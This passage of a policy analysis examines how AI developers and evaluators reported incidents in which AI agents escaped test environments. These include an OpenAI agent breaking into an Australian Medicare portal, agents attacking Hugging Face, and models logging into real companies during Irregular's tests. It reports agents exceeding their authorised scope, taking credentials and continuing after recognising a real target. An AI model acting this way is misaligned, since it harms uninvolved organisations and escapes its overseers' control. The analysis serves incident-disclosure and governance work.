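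The practices are voluntary, and the National Law Review's summary gives no deadline in hours or days for any of these notices. It predicts that courts and others will use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so they might be cited against a developer that kept an intrusion secret. The summary also advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, to keep the findings confidential in litigation. This is sensible for a defendant, but it could discourage a developer from sharing the transcripts that an affected company needs.

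A co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga argues in a TechRadar column that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected victims. None of the victims the column lists was training or evaluating an agent when a model reached it, yet the agencies' document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The co-founder also objects that the agencies tell developers to revoke only the credentials they control, which leaves victims to find and cancel everything else.

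This criticism is partly right. The agencies offer little guidance to a company that receives an unexpected email about a break-in, and a recommended deadline would have helped it. But the column's claim that the document does not cover victims goes too far, since one of the ten practices directly concerns them. The victim also has to revoke its own passwords in any case, because the developer cannot do so, but the developer can list the credentials its model took.

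Some of the column's remedies would not help the companies it is concerned with. It suggests that companies put notification terms in their contracts with AI vendors, but the shared-name company had no known contract with Anthropic. The column's advice that companies make themselves easy to find is more useful.

### How quickly developers and evaluators told others

Anthropic identified its first three cases on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. Three days is reasonable by the standards of the reporting laws, although a weekend's delay matters if stolen credentials still work. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the intrusions.

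Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days after hearing from Anthropic, and UK AISI also informed the developers. But notifying a developer doesn't help an affected company unless someone also contacts that company. An evaluator that finds an intrusion already has the evidence, so it usually makes sense for the evaluator to contact the company at once and copy in the developer.

### The Medicare portal

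The best-documented delay comes from a research task, not a hacking test. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent was supposed to find publicly available statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. After failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a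 small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

Sources disagree on whether the Australian breaches happened in testing or in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that they occurred during evaluation of the model. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) places the Medicare breach in training. OpenAI has also used the phrase "training and evaluation" for its models' contacts with Australian services as a group. Evaluation is more likely because OpenAI's statement to the inquiry is more direct evidence, but no published record settles the question. The accounts agree that the agent involved was internal to OpenAI, not a product in a customer's hands.

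The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
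| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI's delay is usually given as 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) calculates this figure from 18 June to 10 September, which combines the US date of the access with the Australian date of the email. The access took place before dawn on 19 June in Australia, so the actual delay was about 83 days.

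For roughly the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. It found the activity only while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. A reporting law could have prevented the 29-day delay that followed, when OpenAI's security team knew that a government server had a flaw that let outsiders run instructions on it but did not tell the agency that could fix it.

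OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It sent a five-paragraph email to a Services Australia inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The Legal 500 advises every organisation to define a reporting channel in advance, but that works only if someone reads the reports. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the portal stayed online until that evening.

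The warning spread slowly within the government as well. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and a briefing for the minister advised that it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach after nine days, when a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief explained that staff had focused on verifying and containing the breach and searching for further activity. Those are the right priorities for an affected party, so an AI authority needs to be notified separately. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but the Signals Directorate's call with the company's security team in San Francisco was planned for 22 September, 12 days later.

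### What the Australian inquiry established

The parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee is separate from the government's rapid review of the breach and from a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres that also invited Altman, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports.

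Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI delayed contacting those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it is better to inform them with partial information. NIS2 already separates a brief early warning from the fuller report, so an organisation can send the first message while it is still establishing the facts.

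He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for sending it when it could have stayed silent, but the agency had no other protection against the delay. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman in early September without hearing about the breach. Kwon told the committee that Altman had not known of it, although others at OpenAI had.

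OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Information Age reports that, in the week before the hearing, the company said it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of records for such incidents, spending more than $500,000 a day. The scale of the search helps explain why OpenAI took so long to find the Medicare case, but not why it waited another four weeks to report it. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates.

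On 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes clear deadlines for incident reports in its list of these recommendations. The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing a penalty on what a company is required to report, although they could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence.

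Without that protection, a developer that expects a fine has a reason to look less carefully or report less. But a company could also report early mainly to keep damaging facts out of a regulator's case. The committee's exception for independent investigations reduces this risk only if the regulator can get evidence the developer did not hand over, and in cases like these the developer holds most of the evidence.

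On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It did not release the review's findings. The government also announced standards that would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce them. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review's proposals set no reporting rule or start date.

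OpenAI is unlikely to face charges in Australia. The Australian Federal Police told the committee they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of a news report.

The new standards will also have to specify who receives the reports. In the Medicare case, the Australian government was both the affected party and the authority, so one prompt report to the right office could have notified it in both roles. If the affected party were a private company, it would not learn of the incident from a report to the regulator unless the rules also required someone to tell the company.

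## What is disclosed to the public

Most of the legal duties that follow an intrusion require reports only to an authority or an affected company. The public therefore relies largely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish. Developers and evaluators can draw on an established norm in computer security about whom to inform of a software flaw and when to go public.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

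In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its owner privately and waits to publish until the owner has fixed it or an agreed deadline has passed. The delay protects the product's users, because publishing earlier would show attackers how to exploit a flaw that has no fix yet. The deadline gives the owner a reason to hurry. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. It allows only seven if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects users much less.

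OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) records a typical case. Security researchers found three flaws in Google's Gemini products that an attacker could use to extract users' saved information and location. They reported the flaws, and Google patched them.

In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published a guide for software suppliers that want to receive such reports. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the guide advises suppliers to acknowledge a report within a set time, ideally two or three business days, and to assure researchers that good-faith work is authorised. It also advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which a supplier repairs a flaw without telling the public.

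CISA had recently mishandled a report about its own security. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository, and nobody answered his nine emails. The agency learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it, and published its own account on 9 July, 55 days later. Replacing the keys took longer than CISA expected. That would justify some of the delay, because anyone who read about the keys while they still worked could have looked for a copy.

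One part of the Hugging Face case fits this norm well, because OpenAI was in much the same position as any customer who finds a flaw in purchased software. Its agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. On 21 July OpenAI announced, without naming the product, that it had "responsibly disclosed" the flaw to the supplier and was helping to fix it. A week later it identified the product as Artifactory and said it had also reported other flaws that its models had found in the software.

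### When the finder is also the intruder

The norm fits the attack on Hugging Face itself much less well. A researcher normally does only what is needed to show that a flaw exists, whereas OpenAI's agents used flaws to take credentials and private code. Telling Hugging Face about the flaws is useful, but the company also needs to know what the agents did after they got in.

A developer whose model reaches a real system during a test has both the security flaw and the model's behaviour to disclose. Once the affected company fixes a weak password, the public has little further need to know about it. The public's interest in the model lasts longer, because other evaluators may be running the same model and the next company it reaches will have had no warning.

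The incentives also differ from those in ordinary disclosure, where the researcher usually wants to publish and the owner would rather wait, so each limits the other. After a spillover, the developer may want to avoid bad publicity, and the affected company may not want its customers to learn that a guessed password was enough to get in. If both prefer silence, nobody involved has a reason to press for publication.

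AI companies' existing disclosure policies offer little help. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Even good policies are mostly written for researchers reporting weaknesses in a vendor's products, so a company that has found a vendor's agent inside its own network may have no contact for reporting it.

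### When each organisation published

The delays below run from the day an organisation discovered an incident, or heard about it from someone else, to the day it told the public.

| Who published, and about what | Discovery or notice | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, on the attack on its systems | By 13 July, when it cut off the agents | 16 July | At least 3 days |
| OpenAI, on the same attack | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
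| Anthropic, on its tests at Irregular | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| UK AISI, on its own test | 28 July | About 4 August | About 7 days |
| OpenAI, on its model's test at Irregular | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta, on its model's test at Irregular | Late July, from Irregular | About 5 August | About a week |
| Irregular, on the tests it hosted | 27 July, from Anthropic | About 14 August | About 18 days |
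| Google, on its model's test at Irregular | Late July, from Irregular | About 18 September, after press questions | About 7 weeks |

OpenAI published fastest, so its first post had little detail. The company said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. On 28 July it added that the agents had also used four accounts at four other services, and that the unnamed model in the first post was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Readers did not learn about the message board and the roughly 700 agents behind the attack until late August.

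The first post was also unclear about who had noticed the attack. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally", and separately that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. Because it gave no date for OpenAI's discovery, readers could easily think the two companies had noticed at about the same time, but OpenAI noticed a week after Hugging Face. Publishing early was still probably right, since it let other companies start checking for similar activity while OpenAI was investigating. Anthropic started checking two days later.

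Anthropic published while it was still trying to contact one of the three affected organisations. This would be premature under the usual norm of telling a system's owner before the public. But Anthropic did not name any of the organisations, so it could publish sooner without revealing to attackers which systems to target.

Irregular told OpenAI and Google about their cases at around the same time. OpenAI made its case public six days later. Google took 51 days, if it was told on the same day as OpenAI, and confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

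The gap is smaller when measured from the intrusions. Anthropic's earliest July case was three to four months old when the company published it, and Google's cases were roughly four months old. A TechRadar column holds Google responsible for all four months, but the company did not know about the intrusions for about half of that time and chose only the seven-week delay after Irregular notified it.

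Constantin points out that the public learned in stages about what Irregular regarded as a single issue. For weeks, the incidents looked like a series of unrelated breakouts. A joint notice in early August could have stated how many developers the fault had affected, without naming them. An evaluator may need its customers' consent to publish such a notice, so a test contract could settle in advance who publishes it and by when.

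### Google's decision not to publish

Google told the *Journal* why it had not publicly disclosed the intrusions, and other outlets reported its reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google called the case "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment. Google's Heather Adkins said that "the model acted appropriately" because it stopped. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the intrusions had not harmed the companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google did not disclose them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

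Google "ensured the three entities were made aware," Adkins said of the affected companies in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Her wording leaves open when they heard and whether Google or Irregular told them.

There is a reasonable case for Google's position. The affected companies knew about the intrusions, and Irregular had changed its testing process. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered. Anthropic and OpenAI had already explained the fault in the test environment, so defenders would have learned little about it from another announcement. Developers may also search their records less thoroughly if they have to publicise every brief and harmless intrusion.

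The case also partly resembles a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A participant who guesses a password, stops and reports it privately has followed the rules, and the public may never hear about it. Adkins placed the case in a similar tradition by mentioning her security team's long record of reporting issues. But a company that runs a bug bounty has set the rules and invited people to test its systems, while the three companies whose systems Gemini entered had not invited anyone.

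Google's other reasons are weaker than they appear. The isolation of the test environment failed and the model logged in to other companies' systems, so the only safeguard that clearly worked was that the model stopped on its own after it had got in. Outsiders might disagree about whether that counts as appropriate behaviour. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped on its own, and Anthropic published the case anyway.

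Cases where a model behaved well are also worth publishing. If Gemini's training made it stop where Opus 4.7 carried on, other developers could have learned from that in August. If companies publish only the cases they consider serious, the public record will make models look worse than they are, and nobody will be able to work out from it how often models stop.

The absence of harm is therefore a good reason to keep a report short, but not to skip it. Google could have published two paragraphs in August, without the companies' names or anything that would help an attacker. Instead, its handling of the incident resembled the silent fixes that CISA's guide discourages, although the guide covers flaws in suppliers' products, not cases like this one.

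Google does not appear to have broken a public promise. In a November 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google's narrower commitment was that it would aim to share relevant information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Guessing or borrowing a few passwords falls well short of that threshold.

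OpenAI has been more willing to publish older cases. According to Engadget, OpenAI revealed shortly before Google's confirmation that its agents had hacked RubyGems in May. RubyGems is a community-run service that distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. Many programmers install code from it, so people other than its operators had reason to want to know about the hack.

The difference between the two companies suggests that disclosure depends heavily on individual judgement. A report from The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, lists the difficulty of encouraging incident disclosure among the main findings of a 2025 roundtable. This is probably because a developer that discloses an incident is criticised for it, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Staying silent also harms a company if a newspaper finds out, but the company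 may hope that none will.

### The US agencies' advice on publication

The last of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October is "Share Information Publicly". Summaries of it differ on when operators should do so. The Vanguard USA reports that they should share details with the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible". The National Law Review writes that they should share "when and where required", which would add nothing to a company's existing legal duties.

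Two Russian-language summaries support the first version. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) also says companies should disclose early and where appropriate, and adds that they should publish the measures they took and any lessons useful to the rest of the industry. The business magazine Инк says the reason for the practice is that public disclosure is normal in cybersecurity and benefits the whole field.

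Even on the broader reading, the practice would not have settled Google's case. It is voluntary, it appeared a month after Google's confirmation, and a company can always decide that publication isn't appropriate. But the word "early" suggests that a company should not wait for a reporter to call. A company that wants to follow the practice could write down its criteria for publishing before the next incident, when it doesn't yet know whether applying them will embarrass it.

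### What the reports contain

Some developers published detailed findings, while others only confirmed what had happened. The table combines each organisation's first account with what it added later.

| Account | Counts | Model | Dates of the events | Effect on outsiders | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Unknown to it at first | 9 to 13 July | Internal datasets and credentials taken | OpenAI contributed to the later post-mortem |
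| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model | Few at first; a detailed sequence later | Hugging Face's systems and accounts at other services | METR and Redwood Research, on the agents' behaviour |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs searched; six with break-ins | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | Earliest in April; its own response dated by day | Described for each case | Under discussion with METR |
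| UK AISI | 122 runs; 10 with unsanctioned actions | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 to 28 July | Failed attempts, with some limited effects | None known of the whole incident |
| OpenAI, on Irregular | One website | Not named | Date of Irregular's notice only | Site's credentials used | None known |
| Meta | One company | Not named | Not stated | Internal systems changed, without details | None known |
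| Google | Three companies | Not named, but not its latest | May | Reportedly no information retrieved | None known |

Of the developers with cases at Irregular, only Anthropic stated how many runs it had searched. Google's claim that Gemini stopped "in all three" instances is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Three instances in ten runs of the same scenario would suggest that Gemini attacks real companies far more often than three in several thousand would.

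Google's brief statements also left reporters to fill in the details, and their accounts disagree. Engadget reports that one real company shared the fictional target's name, and that the model entered two others after searching for that name online and finding their login details. TechCentral.ie writes that all three companies shared names with fictional ones. The difference affects the remedy, because checking fictional names against registered domains would have protected all three companies in TechCentral.ie's account but perhaps only one in Engadget's.

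Fuller accounts are easier to check. Anthropic described each model separately, so readers can see that ETV Bharat is wrong to suggest that Claude never stopped.

Most of the accounts identify a cause, but a first diagnosis may change, as Anthropic's did in September. Both Anthropic and OpenAI dated later changes to their July posts, so readers can see what each company believed at the time. On 3 August, for example, Anthropic corrected the name it had given for the test in the Hugging Face case.

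Transcripts would let outsiders check a company's interpretation of its model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, but it temporarily withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Outsiders would therefore see the run in which Mythos 5 had persuaded itself it was in a simulation, but not the four in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and continued. Those four runs matter more for judging whether the model was at fault.

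### What can be withheld, and at what cost

Developers have good reason to leave the names of affected companies and detailed attack instructions out of a public report. Naming a company can attract other attackers, particularly if its passwords are weak or its stolen credentials still work, and can damage its reputation over an event it did not cause. Detailed instructions can help people repeat the attack.

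These reasons don't justify withholding everything. A developer can safely name a familiar technique even when publishing a working attack on an unrepaired flaw would be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed that its research model had read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, a decades-old method of sending unauthorized commands to a website's database. Readers could see from this that the model had needed no special skill, and attackers learned nothing new. Some reasons for secrecy are also temporary. Once the affected company has replaced its credentials and fixed the flaw, the developer can publish details it had to withhold in the first week.

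The missing names make it impossible to count the affected organisations. Anthropic's July post describes three, OpenAI's August notice one, Google's statement three and Meta's one, for a total of eight. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a real company that shared a fictional target's name, and Irregular traces the cases to a single test scenario. If all three mean the same company, the total is six, or five if Meta's model entered it too. In either case, several developers' models would have intruded on the same company, which none of the public accounts mentions.

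Irregular could resolve this without naming anyone by publishing how many different organisations were involved. It investigated all the cases and presumably has a list of them.

An outside reviewer can partly make up for redaction by reading the full records and confirming that the public version is fair. This works less well if the developer controls what the reviewer may publish, as OpenAI partly did with the METR team's report. Stating what kinds of material the developer removed, and how much, would help readers judge how far to rely on the rest.

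Affected organisations can also publish their own accounts. Hugging Face did so before it knew who had attacked it, which made it much harder to keep the incident quiet. The TechRadar column recommends that companies also publish near-misses involving the agents they use. The columnist argues that developers can see what an agent sent, but only the company that received it can see what it did there. The same applies to companies whose systems an agent enters without permission. Their logs are the best check on a developer's claim that its model took nothing.

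### Incident databases and shared formats

Public databases collect these scattered accounts. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from journalists, researchers and ordinary users, and editors review each one. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, up to December 2024, and could link 320 to the AI vendors in their study. Most of the public incidents concerned harmful or misleading content rather than the technical weaknesses that vendors' policies usually cover.

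A database of this kind can contain only what somebody has made public. Google's case at Irregular could not have appeared in one until mid-September, so anyone using such a database to compare developers in August would have missed it. An empty entry may mean that a company had no incidents, did not look for them or did not publish them.

Several proposals aim to make reports more complete and easier to compare. Piao and colleagues describe earlier calls for standardised reports of AI flaws, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain to every company it concerns. The fault at Irregular affected several developers at once, so a relay would have suited it.

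ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop also recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to set up a group where organisations can share lessons from incidents. It also plans to examine what technical evidence an AI incident report should include.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' association, warns against merging information sharing with incident reporting, arguing that a combined system may be poorly scoped and hard to enforce. The distinction is sound, since engineers may discuss a half-understood problem more freely in a private exchange than in a formal report. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to write the formal reports, and the public would not have learned of Google's case from a private exchange among developers.

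Some of the proposals are hard to assess. Security Arsenal, a security vendor's blog, describes SAFE, a framework for producing and sharing structured data about AI incidents, and reports that 120 organisations support it. The blog predicts that regulators, insurers and customers will eventually demand such data, much as lists of software components went from a voluntary practice to a condition of many purchases. But support for the framework doesn't show that companies will use it to report their own failures.

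Governments may also exchange reports with each other. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to work with China on a system for disclosing potentially serious AI incidents, TechCentral.ie reports. He presented it as a way to protect global stability, so the two governments could well share reports without informing the public.

CISA's guide recommends the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard for reporting software flaws that describes affected products, versions and fixes. A shared format for reporting spillover from hacking tests would also need to include the model's instructions, the safeguards that were switched off, the number of runs searched, and what the model did once it had evidence that its target was real.
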